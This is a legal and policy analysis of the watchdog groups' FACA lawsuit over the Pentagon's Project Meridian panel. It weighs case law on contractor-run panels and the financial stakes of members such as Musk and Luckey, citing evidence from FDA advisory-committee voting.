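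The most natural defence, building on the October statement, would be that the panel is only one of MITRE's sources and that any recommendations that reach Hegseth will be MITRE's own. Whether running a study through a contractor in this way avoids FACA is legally disputed.

Some known facts fit this account poorly. Hegseth announced the co-leads before the Pentagon chose MITRE, so MITRE did not pick the most prominent experts it is supposed to consult. According to OBOZ.UA, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Hegseth's younger brother Phil, an adviser in the department, took part in one of the panel's meetings at the Pentagon. If members discuss their ideas directly with Pentagon officials, the department is getting their advice before MITRE has evaluated it. The government could answer that an official may listen to a discussion without asking the group for collective advice, and that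 MITRE's report is the only formal product.

The Pentagon could also argue that the court should not stop the study even if the watchdogs are right about the law. Judges weigh the public interest before issuing an injunction, and they give considerable weight to the military's view of its needs. The Supreme Court did so in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 2008, when it lifted restrictions on the Navy's use of sonar in training despite the possible harm to whales. Hegseth's warnings about the speed of technological change would support a similar argument. But the Navy was defending exercises for crews about to deploy, while Meridian concerns weapons for the next 10 to 20 years. The Pentagon would therefore have to explain why it could not take a few weeks to file a charter and publish a notice.

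## Whether Project Meridian is an advisory committee in law

FACA applies to Project Meridian only if the people advising it form an "advisory committee" that the Pentagon "established or utilized". Courts have read both verbs narrowly. In two cases the federal appeals court in Washington, whose decisions bind Judge Jackson, held that panels run by government contractors fell outside the Act. The Pentagon's emphasis on MITRE suggests it will rely on those cases. But in both cases the contractor chose the panel's members, whereas Hegseth named Musk, Luckey and Gingrich before the Pentagon selected MITRE. On the facts now public, the watchdogs have the stronger argument about who created the panel, but much less evidence about who controls its work.

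### The definition and its exemptions

Section 1001 of title 5 of the United States Code defines an advisory committee as any committee, board, panel, task force or "similar group", or any subgroup of one, that the president or a federal agency has established or utilized to obtain advice or recommendations. The definition does not depend on what a group is called, so calling Meridian a study does not take its panel outside the Act.

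Congress exempted from the Act committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, committees created by the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Public Administration, and committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. The Pentagon has no such general exemption, and a judge has applied the Act to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

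The GSA lists more exclusions in its rules, in section 102-3.40 of title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Some of them could matter here:

- groups that a non-federal body, such as a contractor, creates, as long as the executive branch does not actually manage or control them;
- groups whose members advise officials as individuals and not collectively;
- groups whose work is mainly operational, meaning that they carry out decisions instead of advising on them.

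The exclusion for contractors' groups suits the Pentagon best, but it has two conditions. A body outside the government must have created the panel, and the government must not be running it. If the Pentagon created the panel or is running it, hiring MITRE to manage the study would not bring the panel within this exclusion.

### Whether the members form a group

In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), the appeals court explained what makes a group of people a committee. A doctors' association wanted access to the meetings of a task force on health care reform that President Clinton had set up under Hillary Clinton. The association argued that the task force could not use the exemption for all-government committees because the First Lady was not a federal employee. The court treated her as the equivalent of a federal official for this purpose, so the task force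 was exempt.

The court was less sure about the task force's working group, which had several hundred people, including outside consultants. It sent the case back for more facts and told the trial judge to look for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. It also asked whether the members gave their advice as a group or individually.

Meridian's panel seems to meet this test. The Pentagon published a list of members, and Hegseth gave them leaders, a subject and a deadline. The Pentagon could reply that MITRE collects each member's opinion separately, much as a researcher might interview 21 specialists. That reply is less convincing because the members met as what the Pentagon called a full board.

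The same court made such cases harder for plaintiffs to win in *In re Cheney* in 2005. Vice President Dick Cheney had led a group that drafted the Bush administration's energy policy, and all its official members worked for the government. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club alleged that energy executives had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The court ordered the case dismissed, holding that an outsider legally becomes a member of an official committee only if the president gives that person a vote or, if the committee works by consensus, a veto.

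This decision mainly protects the government from claims about hidden members, which the watchdogs do not need to make because the Pentagon announced the outsiders by name. Government lawyers might still argue that Musk and the others have no vote on MITRE's report, just as the executives had no vote on Cheney's. That comparison is weak because the executives were visitors to a committee of officials, and nobody has described such a committee at the centre of Meridian.

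Appointing the co-leads as special government employees would not qualify the panel for the exemption either, because that status is temporary and the exemption requires full-time or permanent part-time employment.

### What happened to the lawsuits over DOGE

Musk's last government role, at DOGE, led to several lawsuits under the same definition. In November 2024 Donald Trump said that DOGE would give advice from outside the government, which is roughly what an advisory committee does. Lawyers prepared their cases on that basis and filed the first on the day of Trump's inauguration in January 2025. But that day Trump signed an order placing DOGE inside the Executive Office of the President, and its staff were soon examining agencies' computer systems and helping to cancel contracts.

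The change let the government argue that FACA did not apply to DOGE, either because DOGE consisted of federal employees or because it was carrying out policy instead of advising on it. The government also told a court that Musk was a special government employee who advised the president and did not work for DOGE. Plaintiffs who had sued over a committee of outsiders now had to prove that one existed alongside the official body.

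Public Citizen dropped its suit, so that case produced no decision on whether DOGE was a committee. In an amended complaint, the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity (2026) instead accused agencies including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of withholding information about the DOGE teams working inside them. It combined its FACA claim with one under the Freedom of Information Act.

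The DOGE litigation does not seem to have given the Meridian plaintiffs a useful ruling on the definition of an advisory committee. The introduction to CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) quotes the veterans' case of 2021 but no DOGE decision. The plaintiffs have better facts this time, because the panel's members have kept their jobs in business and no one has reported that they are running Pentagon programmes. The new difficulty is that MITRE, a contractor, was hired to run the panel, whereas no contractor was hired to run DOGE.

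### How courts read "established" and "utilized"

The narrow reading began with *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*, the 1989 Supreme Court case about the American Bar Association's advice on judicial nominees. Public Citizen and its co-plaintiff conceded that the government had not established the association's committee but argued that the Justice Department obviously utilized it.

Justice William Brennan accepted that this was true in the ordinary sense of the word, but he rejected the argument because a literal reading would cover almost any organisation a president consulted. In one example from Silberman's account of the case in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala* (1997), the White House would need to file a charter before asking a veterans' post for its opinion of military policy. Brennan concluded that Congress meant to cover only groups with close ties to the government.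 The bar association's committee was private, the executive branch had not formed it, and it took no public money.

The appeals court has since turned this reasoning into tests. An agency "established" a committee if it formed the committee. It "utilized" a committee that somebody else formed if agency officials actually manage or control the committee, or if the body that formed it is "quasi-public", meaning that the government helped create that body or is deeply involved in it.

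Control is hard to prove. In *Washington Legal Foundation v. United States Sentencing Commission* (1994), two Justice Department officials sat on a working group about punishing environmental crimes. The court held that their membership did not amount to control of the group by the department, even if they significantly influenced the discussions.

The most recent of the main decisions, *VoteVets Action Fund v. United States Department of Veterans Affairs* (2021), is more favorable to plaintiffs. The trial judge had dismissed the veterans' group's complaint, but the appeals court revived it, finding that the group had alleged enough for its FACA claim to proceed. Because the department had never announced a committee, the ruling means that an agency cannot avoid the Act simply by leaving out the formalities. But the court was only deciding whether the allegations, if true, would state a valid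 claim, while Judge Jackson may have to decide the facts about Meridian.

### Two panels run by contractors

Public Citizen, through its Health Research Group, was also on the losing side of the first contractor case. In 1988 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for bids to supply expert advice on the safety of food and cosmetics, but did not ask for a panel. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, a private body representing biomedical researchers, suggested using temporary groups of experts and won the contract. The only other bidder had not proposed panels.

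The FDA later ordered a study from the federation on food safety issues in the coming decade, a subject about as open-ended as Meridian's. The order required the federation to assemble a panel, review its work and write a report for the agency. The federation chose seven experts. The plaintiffs sued for access just before the panel's first meeting in January 1989, which was partly public and partly private.

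The plaintiffs won in the trial court. The judge reasoned that the FDA had established the panel by requiring it in the order, and had utilized it because the advice the FDA would receive was really the panel's. After the Supreme Court decided the bar association case, the appeals court reversed. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the appeals court, wrote in *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990) that the federation had established the panel. It had proposed the panel, chosen all the members, set the agenda and scheduled the meetings, and it would have reviewed the results.

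Both sides agreed that the federation itself was exempt, because Congress had not meant FACA to cover organisations that work for the government under contract. Ginsburg suggested that this was because contractors already have to follow purchasing rules, including rules on conflicts of interest. That reasoning applies well to MITRE, but less well to Musk and Luckey if they have no contract of their own with the project.

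Ginsburg also noted that the federation had final responsibility for deciding whether the science was valid and was not there to "rubber stamp" the panel's advice. She pointed to a 1983 case about a survey of government costs by private-sector executives, in which the court had suggested that FACA might apply if an intermediary passed on a group's recommendations with little independent thought. That suggestion could help the watchdogs if MITRE's analysts turn out to have changed very little.

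The second case is closer to Meridian because the idea of a panel came from the government. The EPA had drafted an update of its report on how benzene causes cancer and hired a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to organise a review by outside scientists. Daniel Byrd, a toxicologist, asked for the notes the panel's members had written before their meeting. The EPA refused three times, and he sued.

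The EPA had considerable influence over this panel. It gave the firm a list of 24 scientists, from which the firm chose four of the six members, and reserved the right to approve the final choice. It wrote the questions the panel had to answer and put them to the members in a conference call. EPA employees took part in the meeting, and one opened it. The agency could also comment on the draft report.

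Even so, Henderson (1999), writing for the majority in *Byrd v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the EPA had neither established nor utilized the panel. The firm was free to look beyond the EPA's list and did so for two members. It paid the panellists, ran the meeting and wrote the report, and there was no evidence that the EPA's comments had changed the text. Byrd argued that the EPA had in effect created the panel by deciding that it needed one and hiring somebody to arrange it. Henderson answered that what mattered was who had chosen the members.

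She based her decision on what the EPA had done, not on what its contract allowed it to do, and that limit could help the watchdogs. The EPA had accepted the firm's list without changes, and she wrote that the result "might have been different" if the agency had used its power over the selection.

Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point, though he called the question close. He argued that an agency establishes a panel if it has real control over the panel's members and subject when the panel begins. He thought the EPA's veto power mattered even though the agency had never used it, because a contractor would avoid choosing people its client would probably reject. He compared the majority's view to believing that presidents ignore senators' opinions when they nominate judges. Williams's account of how contractors behave seems realistic, but Judge Jackson has to follow the majority.

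Thomas Bartman, the lawyer who argued the case for Byrd and lost, warned in *Byrd v. EPA* (Bartman 2000) that agencies could now escape nearly all of FACA's duties by having a contractor set up their committees. He was hardly neutral, but his warning describes quite well what the watchdogs believe the Pentagon is doing. The warning does go further than the court's opinion, which does not protect an agency that picks the panel itself and then hires a contractor.

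The government defended the result on similarly narrow grounds. In its *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, which urged the Supreme Court not to take the case, the Justice Department said the contractor had selected the panel's members, supervised its only meeting and written its report. The Court declined to hear the case.

### Who formed the Meridian panel

The table sets the two panels beside Meridian's.

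| | *Food Chemical News* (1990) | *Byrd* (1999) | Project Meridian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who had the idea of using a panel?** | The contractor | The EPA | Apparently Hegseth |
| **Who chose the members?** | The contractor | The contractor, taking four of six from the EPA's list | Hegseth chose the three co-leads; it is not clear who chose the rest |
| **Who set the subject?** | The FDA set the topic and the contractor set the agenda | The EPA | Hegseth set the task; nobody has published the agendas |
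| **Who ran the meetings?** | The contractor | The contractor | Unknown |
| **Who writes the report?** | The contractor | The contractor | MITRE |

The watchdogs' best evidence is that the Pentagon selected MITRE only after Hegseth had named the co-leads. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026) dates MITRE's announcement of its role to 2 October, the day after the Pentagon photographed the full board's first meeting.

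MITRE may have been involved before it said so publicly, and may have suggested some of the members. But assembling a board of senior executives and retired officials normally takes longer than a day, so somebody had probably invited most of them before the speech. If Pentagon officials sent those invitations, it is hard to see how MITRE established the panel. *Byrd* would then help the watchdogs, because the EPA in that case let its contractor choose the members, whereas the Pentagon would have chosen them itself.

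The Pentagon's best argument is that the memorandum called for a partner organisation from the start, so officials did not invent MITRE's role after the criticism began. Government lawyers could say that Hegseth conceived of a study and hired a contractor to carry it out, roughly as the EPA did.

In reply, Scott Amey of POGO told Federal News Network that the memorandum does not describe a contractor's service. That goes a little too far, given the partner organisation, but his objection is stronger regarding the choice of participants. The FDA had asked only for expert advice, and using a panel was its contractor's idea. Hegseth's memorandum, by contrast, already describes the kinds of people who would take part, and he announced the most important of them himself.

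Hegseth may have chosen only the three co-leads, with MITRE choosing everyone else. The Pentagon could then compare Meridian with *Byrd*, where most members came from the EPA's list. But the EPA's contractor could have ignored that list, while MITRE could hardly have rejected three people whom the defence secretary had just publicly presented as the project's leaders.

In that situation, the watchdogs could also argue that the three co-leads are an advisory committee in their own right, whoever recruited the wider panel, because the Act covers subgroups. The veterans' case also involved just three men. To succeed, the watchdogs would probably have to show that Musk, Luckey and Gingrich advise the Pentagon together and are not simply chairing MITRE's discussions.

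### Who controls the panel

If the judge finds that MITRE formed the panel, the watchdogs can still win by showing that the Pentagon manages or controls it. They allege in their complaint that the department's leaders created the panel and direct it. The memorandum put Michael in charge of the initiative, according to MeriTalk, and the co-leads work under him.

That suggests control of the project, but perhaps not of the panel. Every agency supervises its contractors, and Michael could direct the overall project while MITRE decides what the panel discusses. The Pentagon has said that a research center run by MITRE will manage the study and write the final report, according to The Dispute Index. The presence of officials at the meetings would not prove much either, since EPA staff joined in the benzene discussion and the agency still won.

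Stronger evidence would show that Michael or his staff set the panel's agendas, chaired its meetings or told members which recommendations to drop. Stressing how closely he supervises the executives might reassure people who fear that they are running the study, but close supervision would count against the Pentagon in court.

### Whether MITRE is "quasi-public"

FACA could apply on one more ground, even if MITRE had chosen every member and run every meeting. This ground comes from a dispute over a guide to the care of laboratory animals, which federal agencies used in their regulations. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences was revising the guide and had closed its working meetings. Officials had attended the first meeting and suggested topics but took no further part, so the government did not control the work.

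The appeals court held that the government had still utilized the committee, because it relied on the committee's work and the academy was quasi-public. Silberman judged the academy's status by who had formed and funded it and whether its purpose was to advise the government. Congress had chartered it in 1863 to investigate scientific subjects for federal departments, which paid the expenses of that work. He wrote that it did not matter that the charter called the academy a private corporation, or that the government could not appoint its leaders.

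MITRE shares some of these features, since its research centers exist to serve federal agencies and depend on their money. It is closer to the government than Eastern Research Group was. In *Byrd*, Henderson did not consider this route because the government had no part in creating that firm.

A judge would have good reasons to hesitate, however. Unlike the academy, MITRE was not created by statute, and it does technical work for its clients as well as giving advice. The GSA's exclusion for contractors' groups also depends only on whether the executive branch manages or controls them. And if panels convened by MITRE were automatically covered, panels convened by many other research centers that agencies have used for decades might be too.

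Later in 1997, Congress responded to the animal-care decision by exempting committees created by the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration, and gave the academies a lighter set of openness rules. The watchdogs could argue that Congress knew how to exempt organisations and did not add MITRE to the list. The Pentagon could reply that Congress plainly disliked the result and had no reason to think of MITRE, which was not involved. The watchdogs' argument is probably their third choice, but it complicates the Pentagon's defence, because insisting that MITRE created the panel may lead the judge to examine what kind of organisation MITRE is.

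### The missing facts

Most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary administrative details that the Pentagon and MITRE have not published. The most useful would be:

- who invited the members other than the co-leads, when they did so, and whether MITRE could have refused anyone;
- what the Pentagon's order to MITRE says about a panel, and on what date MITRE accepted it;
- who pays the members' expenses, sets the agendas and chairs the meetings;
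- whether the members vote on recommendations or present them directly to Hegseth or Michael;
- how much of the panel's advice MITRE's analysts reject or rewrite, and whether Pentagon officials edit the drafts.

Who invited the panelists matters most. If the Pentagon did, the watchdogs could probably win on "established" alone, and MITRE's authorship of the report would matter much less. If MITRE picked most of the panel independently, the watchdogs would have to rely more on the co-leads, Michael's control or MITRE's quasi-public character.

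Judge Jackson's preservation order covers many of the documents needed to answer these questions. It applies to meeting invitations, emails, drafts and notes, including material that MITRE holds, according to IBTimes UK. The watchdogs cannot yet read any of them, so their request for a quick ruling carries some risk. In the benzene case, much of the evidence about the panel came from sworn statements by an EPA official and an employee of the contractor. Byrd asked for time to look for undisclosed contacts between the agency and the panel, but the court refused because he could only say that such contacts might exist.

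The Pentagon could try to defend itself in the same way, with a sworn statement that MITRE selected the panel and runs its meetings. The watchdogs would have stronger grounds than Byrd to ask for more evidence, because a speech, a memorandum and a photograph seem to contradict that account.

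## What the members stand to gain, and whether a stake changes advice

Several members of the panel run or invest in companies that could sell the Pentagon what Project Meridian recommends. Their potential gains are hard to estimate because the best-known contract figures combine money the Pentagon has committed with money it may never spend. It is also uncertain whether these interests will change the members' advice. The best evidence comes from drug regulation, where advisers with ties to a single company were more likely to vote for its product. Musk and Luckey have a much more direct interest than those advisers did, because they could be advising the Pentagon to buy their own companies' products.

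### The members and their companies

The table lists the members and companies that Drudge Retort and El Cronista (2026) name, along with what each company sells and what is known of its Pentagon business. It also includes the members with no reported stake.

| Member | Company or fund | What it sells | Pentagon business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | Rocket launches, satellites, communications and the Grok chatbot | More than $8 billion in contracts announced in 2026 |
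| Palmer Luckey | Anduril | Drones, surveillance equipment and autonomous weapons | About $25 billion by the watchdogs' count, probably most of it a ceiling |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Databases and cloud computing | Shares a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies |
| An executive | Saronic Technologies | Autonomous ships | Builds uncrewed boats for the Navy |
| An executive | Hadrian Automation | Parts from highly automated factories | Supplies weapons makers and the Navy's submarine programme |
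| An executive | Agility Robotics | Humanoid robots | Sells mainly to warehouses and factories |
| Several investors | Holdings in other defence companies | Varies | Indirect, through those companies |
| Former officials and officers | No stake reported | – | Unclear, since some may now work for contractors or sit on their boards |
| Newt Gingrich | No defence company | – | None known |

Existing contracts don't fully show what a member could gain. Agility does little business with the Pentagon today, so a recommendation to develop humanoid robots for the military could change its prospects more than Oracle's. Besides SpaceX, Musk has Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot, and Neuralink, which makes brain implants, so he may have a stake in robotics and biotechnology as well as in AI.

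Gingrich has a different kind of tie. The Daily Beast notes that Trump appointed Gingrich's wife ambassador to Switzerland and Liechtenstein last year. The appointment might make Gingrich reluctant to contradict the administration, but it gives him no reason to prefer one weapon over another.

### How many members have a stake

The watchdogs count 19 of the panel's members, or 90 per cent, as private-sector, but some of them may not have a stake in the panel's advice. The count would include a professor at a private university but leave out a serving official who owned shares in a drone company.

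When they sued, CREW and the other plaintiffs said in a statement that "more than a dozen" members besides Musk and Luckey have substantial financial interests in the recommendations. That makes at least 15 of the 21, or about 70 per cent. This is consistent with the larger count of private-sector members, since up to four of them may have no interest that the plaintiffs consider substantial.

The smaller count matters more. It is fairly robust, because the watchdogs would have to be wrong about at least five of those 15 people before members with a stake stopped being a majority. Confirming it would require knowing each member's shareholdings, fund investments and company board seats, as well as their main job.

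### What the $8 billion and $25 billion figures count

WXXI News took the SpaceX figure, more than $8 billion in 2026, from government contract announcements. The total is plausible, since one Space Force award in May was worth $4.16 billion, about half of it. El Cronista reports that most of the company's contracts this year are for building and launching military satellites.

In their complaint, as the article in Drudge Retort describes it, the watchdogs say SpaceX "holds" about $8 billion in defence contracts and Anduril about $25 billion. But the $8 billion covers only about nine months of announcements and leaves out older contracts that SpaceX is still carrying out. In April 2025, for example, the Space Force assigned the company a series of launches expected to be worth about $5.9 billion. The Anduril figure does not seem to be limited to one year, so comparing the two numbers misleadingly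 makes Anduril look like a contractor three times the size of SpaceX.

Most of the $25 billion probably comes from one agreement. In March 2026 the Army announced a contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion and lasting up to ten years. It combined more than 120 purchasing arrangements, so some of that total covers things the Army might have bought from Anduril anyway.

The $20 billion is the most the Army can spend under the contract. Under a large framework contract like this one, the Army places separate orders over several years. Each order obligates some money, which means it legally commits the Army to pay a particular sum. An agency can normally make that commitment only when Congress has provided the money. If the Army places no orders, the company usually receives at most a small guaranteed minimum.

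Anduril's revenue from all its customers was about $1 billion in 2024. It has grown quickly since, but the comparison gives an idea of how far a contract's ceiling can exceed a company's sales.

Adding up contract ceilings can also count the same money many times. The Missile Defense Agency has approved more than 1,000 companies to compete for work under a contract with a ceiling of $151 billion, much of it connected with the Golden Dome missile-defence system. Each company could truthfully say it has a place on a $151 billion contract, though many may never receive an order.

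The obligations recorded in the government's public spending database would be a better measure of the members' current business. Defence entries appear there after about 90 days, so the figures for late 2026 will not be complete until well after the panel's January deadline.

Even so, a ceiling is valuable to a company before the first order arrives. If the panel recommended a type of drone that the Army's agreement with Anduril already covers, the Army could order it without holding a new competition. Most of Meridian's recommendations would have to go through many more steps before they led to a sale.

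### Following one recommendation to a contract

Donald Sherman of CREW said in a POGO press release that Meridian could secretly advise the Pentagon to "give a ton of money to the defense contractors behind it". In most cases, several other groups would have to agree before the contractors got the money. Musk's stake could matter if, for example, the panel recommended that the United States buy more satellites for tracking missiles, because SpaceX builds and launches satellites. Nobody has reported that the panel will recommend this.

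The Space Force would first turn the idea into a requirement, which sets out what the satellites must do. An adviser's interest could have its greatest effect here, because technical choices favour some companies over others. A requirement for hundreds of cheap satellites within two years would suit SpaceX, which mass-produces satellites and owns the rockets to launch them. A requirement for a few dozen highly sensitive satellites in higher orbits would be better for some of the older contractors. Musk could influence that choice without mentioning SpaceX, and he might sincerely believe that many cheap satellites are better.

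MITRE's analysts and the Space Force's own engineers could test that belief. As a later check, a council of senior officers from across the armed forces used to review the services' major requirements, but in August 2025 the Pentagon ended most of those reviews and left the services to approve their own requirements.

The Pentagon would next have to include the satellites in its budget request, where they would compete for money with ships, ammunition and soldiers' pay. Cost analysts in the defence secretary's office could dispute the price or suggest a cheaper way to do the same job. A report delivered on 28 January 2027 would also come too late to shape much of that year's request, which presidents usually send to Congress in February or later. Unless officials found money in an existing budget, the first request to reflect the advice fully would reach Congress in 2028.

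Congress could then refuse the money, reduce it or attach conditions. Its members also hear from companies that would lose business, which gives legislators a reason to look for weaknesses in the plan. But SpaceX could also lobby for the satellites and cite the panel's report as expert support. Unless the report made Musk's role in the recommendation clear, a legislator might mistake the recommendation for independent advice.

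If Congress provided the money, companies would normally bid for the work. In December 2025 the Space Development Agency, which buys satellites of this kind for the Space Force, ordered 72 missile-tracking satellites from Lockheed Martin, L3Harris, Rocket Lab and Northrop Grumman for a total of about $3.5 billion. Advice to buy those satellites would have sent the manufacturing work to SpaceX's rivals, although SpaceX could still have earned money by launching them.

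A losing bidder could also protest to the GAO, which normally has to decide within 100 days. Competition offers less protection if the Pentagon concludes that only one company can meet the requirement, or if officials use an agreement outside the ordinary purchasing rules, which the GAO has little power to review.

At the average price in the December order, an award the size of SpaceX's $4.16 billion contract would pay for about 85 satellites. Suppose the winner made a 10 per cent profit and the adviser owned 40 per cent of the company. The adviser's share would be about $166 million, spread over several years. That is tiny next to Musk's fortune, so one contract may tempt him less than it would tempt the head of a young company that depends on winning its first big programme.

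After the award, independent tests could reveal that the satellites do not work as well as their supporters promised. This check has also weakened, because Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to fewer than 50 people in May 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has warned that cuts to testing and to assessments of civilian harm make it harder to be sure that weapons using AI will work as promised.

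These checks work better on a single purchase than on a general change in how the Pentagon plans to fight. A former senior defence official told WXXI News that the study could recommend more drones and space-based equipment, which Musk's and Luckey's companies build, and fewer tanks, which they do not. If that advice were wrong, a later competition among drone makers would not correct it, because tank makers would not be bidding. MITRE, the services, the cost analysts or Congress would have to correct it earlier.

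### Evidence from drug committees

Several critics assume that the members' interests will affect their advice. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told WXXI News that contractors "all want to sell stuff" and that Musk was not taking part "as a neutral public service". In early October, *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) criticised Hegseth for "inviting conflicts of interest".

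Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk to co-lead US effort to study future of warfare* quotes Hegseth as saying that there are "obvious biases and risks" when the Pentagon both asks the questions and answers them. His concern is fair, since officers may defend the programmes on which they built their careers, and a service may resist a technology that makes its favourite weapon less important. But those biases do not cancel out a contractor's, and a panel that leans towards industry could add new ones.

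The effect of a financial interest on military advice is hard to measure because defence panels rarely publish how each member voted. Better data exist for drug regulation. The FDA asks committees of outside experts to vote, usually in public, on questions such as whether a new medicine is safe and effective, and it has published information about the members' financial ties.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter, a health policy researcher, used these records in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). She studied 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with ties to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) to members with no ties to any company the decision would affect.

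Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members without ties. If a member without ties had an even chance of supporting the sponsor, that would raise the chance to about 60 per cent. Members who served on an advisory board for the sponsor but for none of its competitors had 4.97 times the odds, which would raise an even chance to about 83 per cent. The second result comes from a smaller group, so its size is less certain.

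Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with no ties. Pham-Kanter's estimate for them was slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. It seems plausible that someone who takes money from several rivals has less reason to favour any one of them.

An earlier study by Peter Lurie and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2006, found a weaker effect. They examined 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004, at which 28 per cent of the voting advisers disclosed a conflict of interest but only 1 per cent stepped aside. Some kinds of conflict were weakly associated with voting, but excluding the advisers with conflicts would not have changed the majority's decision at any meeting. The result is more credible because some of the researchers worked at Public Citizen, which has long campaigned against such conflicts.

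In February 2005 an FDA committee considered the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, which researchers had linked to heart attacks and strokes. It voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market and 17 to 13 that Bextra could stay. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 advisers had ties to the drugs' makers, and that nine of those ten had supported each drug. Without those ten votes, the committee would have opposed both. The advice was not binding, and two months later the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra. Vioxx never returned to sale.

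These studies cannot prove that money changed anyone's mind. Companies prefer to hire experts who already think well of their products, so some advisers might have voted the same way without being paid. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the incentives at random, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore did in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had looked at the jar more closely.

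When the researchers paid advisers for accurate estimates, the advisers suggested about $16 on average. When they paid advisers for getting the other person to guess high, the average rose to about $20, and to about $24 if the other person also learned about the incentive. The people receiving the advice made some allowance for the conflict, but not enough. The amounts at stake were small and the setting was artificial, but the experiment suggests that an incentive can change advice and that disclosing it may not solve the problem.

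Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest can also leave a panel with less expertise. In 2007 Eastern Research Group, the consulting firm from the benzene case, studied FDA committees at the agency's request. It found members with financial ties tended to have more expertise, and it doubted that the FDA could easily find equally qualified people without such ties. The same may be true of autonomous weapons, where companies employ many of the engineers who have built them.

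### How well the drug evidence fits a weapons study

The people in the drug studies had weaker financial interests than Meridian's best-known members. Most had received consulting fees, research grants or similar payments, or owned some shares. The FDA lets an industry representative sit on a drug committee but not vote, so Pham-Kanter's figures do not cover anyone in the position of Musk or Luckey. Their interests are closest to the exclusive ties for which she found an effect. It would be surprising if those interests had no effect on their advice, but her odds ratios cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be.

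A drug committee also answers a narrower question than Meridian does. It votes on one product from one company, after the FDA's scientists have reviewed the trials. Meridian's members can suggest almost any weapon for a war that may be 20 years away, and there is much less evidence to contradict them. Vague questions leave more room for self-interest, even in someone who is trying to be fair.

Pham-Kanter's finding about ties to competing companies could reassure the Pentagon, because the panel includes executives and investors from several firms. The finding applies quite well when the panel compares suppliers. If Musk praised a SpaceX satellite, an investor in another space company would have a reason to object. But rivals' interests offset each other only when one of them has to lose. Nearly all the companies in the table would gain if the Pentagon spent more on autonomous systems and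 less on tanks, so their interests align on that question.

Some rivals may also be partners. In April 2025 Reuters reported that SpaceX, Anduril and the software company Palantir were bidding together for a part of Golden Dome that would track missiles from space. Musk said the report was not true. If companies on the panel form such partnerships, they will have less reason to criticise each other's proposals.

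Publicity may also have restrained the drug advisers, since anyone could find out how they had voted. Meridian's members meet in private, and it is not clear whether they vote at all. On the other hand, a drug can go on sale soon after a favourable vote, whereas a weapon has to get through the budget and purchasing process. A 2019 study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that even the FDA departed from its committees' advice in about a fifth of cases between 2008 and 2015, usually by being more restrictive.

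The research makes it reasonable to expect members to lean towards technologies that their companies sell. Such advice could still be right, because people without a seat on the panel want some of the same things. *Headlines*, a newsletter on defence purchasing, urged the Navy to buy drones quickly, with "a diverse array of platforms and payloads from multiple vendors". If Meridian recommends something similar, its members' interests may have made little difference. Advice that closely matched one member's product and left no room for alternatives would be stronger evidence of bias.

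### Eric Schmidt's AI investments

The closest precedent in national security is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created it in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for its security, and Eric Schmidt chaired it until it finished in 2021. Its 15 members included several technology executives, including Safra Catz, who is now on the Meridian panel. In its final report, the commission urged the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

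In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. One of these, in the start-up Beacon, came about five months after his appointment. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed them.

People at two of the groups now suing over Meridian criticised him at the time. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office who was then at POGO, said that someone steering the government's AI policy should not also be investing in the industry. Craig Holman of Public Citizen called the arrangement a conflict of interest, though he thought it was legal.

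Schmidt's defenders can reasonably argue that the commission might well have asked for more money under any chairman. Many people in both parties were already worried that China would overtake the United States in AI, and commissioners from universities and research institutes signed the same report. His investments may still have influenced the commission's advice, for example on which kinds of research it favoured, but there is no similar commission under another chairman to compare it with.

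The case resembles Meridian more closely than the drug studies do, because the commission also gave broad advice on technology that its members' companies could sell. It is weaker evidence, though, because it shows only that a conflict existed, not whether it affected the advice. Schmidt had investments in dozens of AI companies, so he had more reason to favour AI spending in general than any particular product, whereas Musk and Luckey have reasons to favour both.

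Congress also gave that commission more protection against a one-sided result. Legislators from both parties chose most of its members, while the Pentagon announced Meridian's. The commission worked for more than two years and its final report was 756 pages long, so readers who knew nothing about Schmidt's investments could still check much of the reasoning behind its recommendations. Meridian has 120 days to finish its work, and its public report can be at most 30 pages, so outside experts will have much less to check.

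## What the law requires on balance and conflicts of interest

FACA requires officials to balance the views on a federal advisory committee fairly and to protect its advice from improper influence, but it doesn't bar members who could profit from that advice. A criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, forbids government employees to take part in certain matters that affect their finances. It applies to Musk and Luckey only if they count as government employees, and the Pentagon has not disclosed whether they do.

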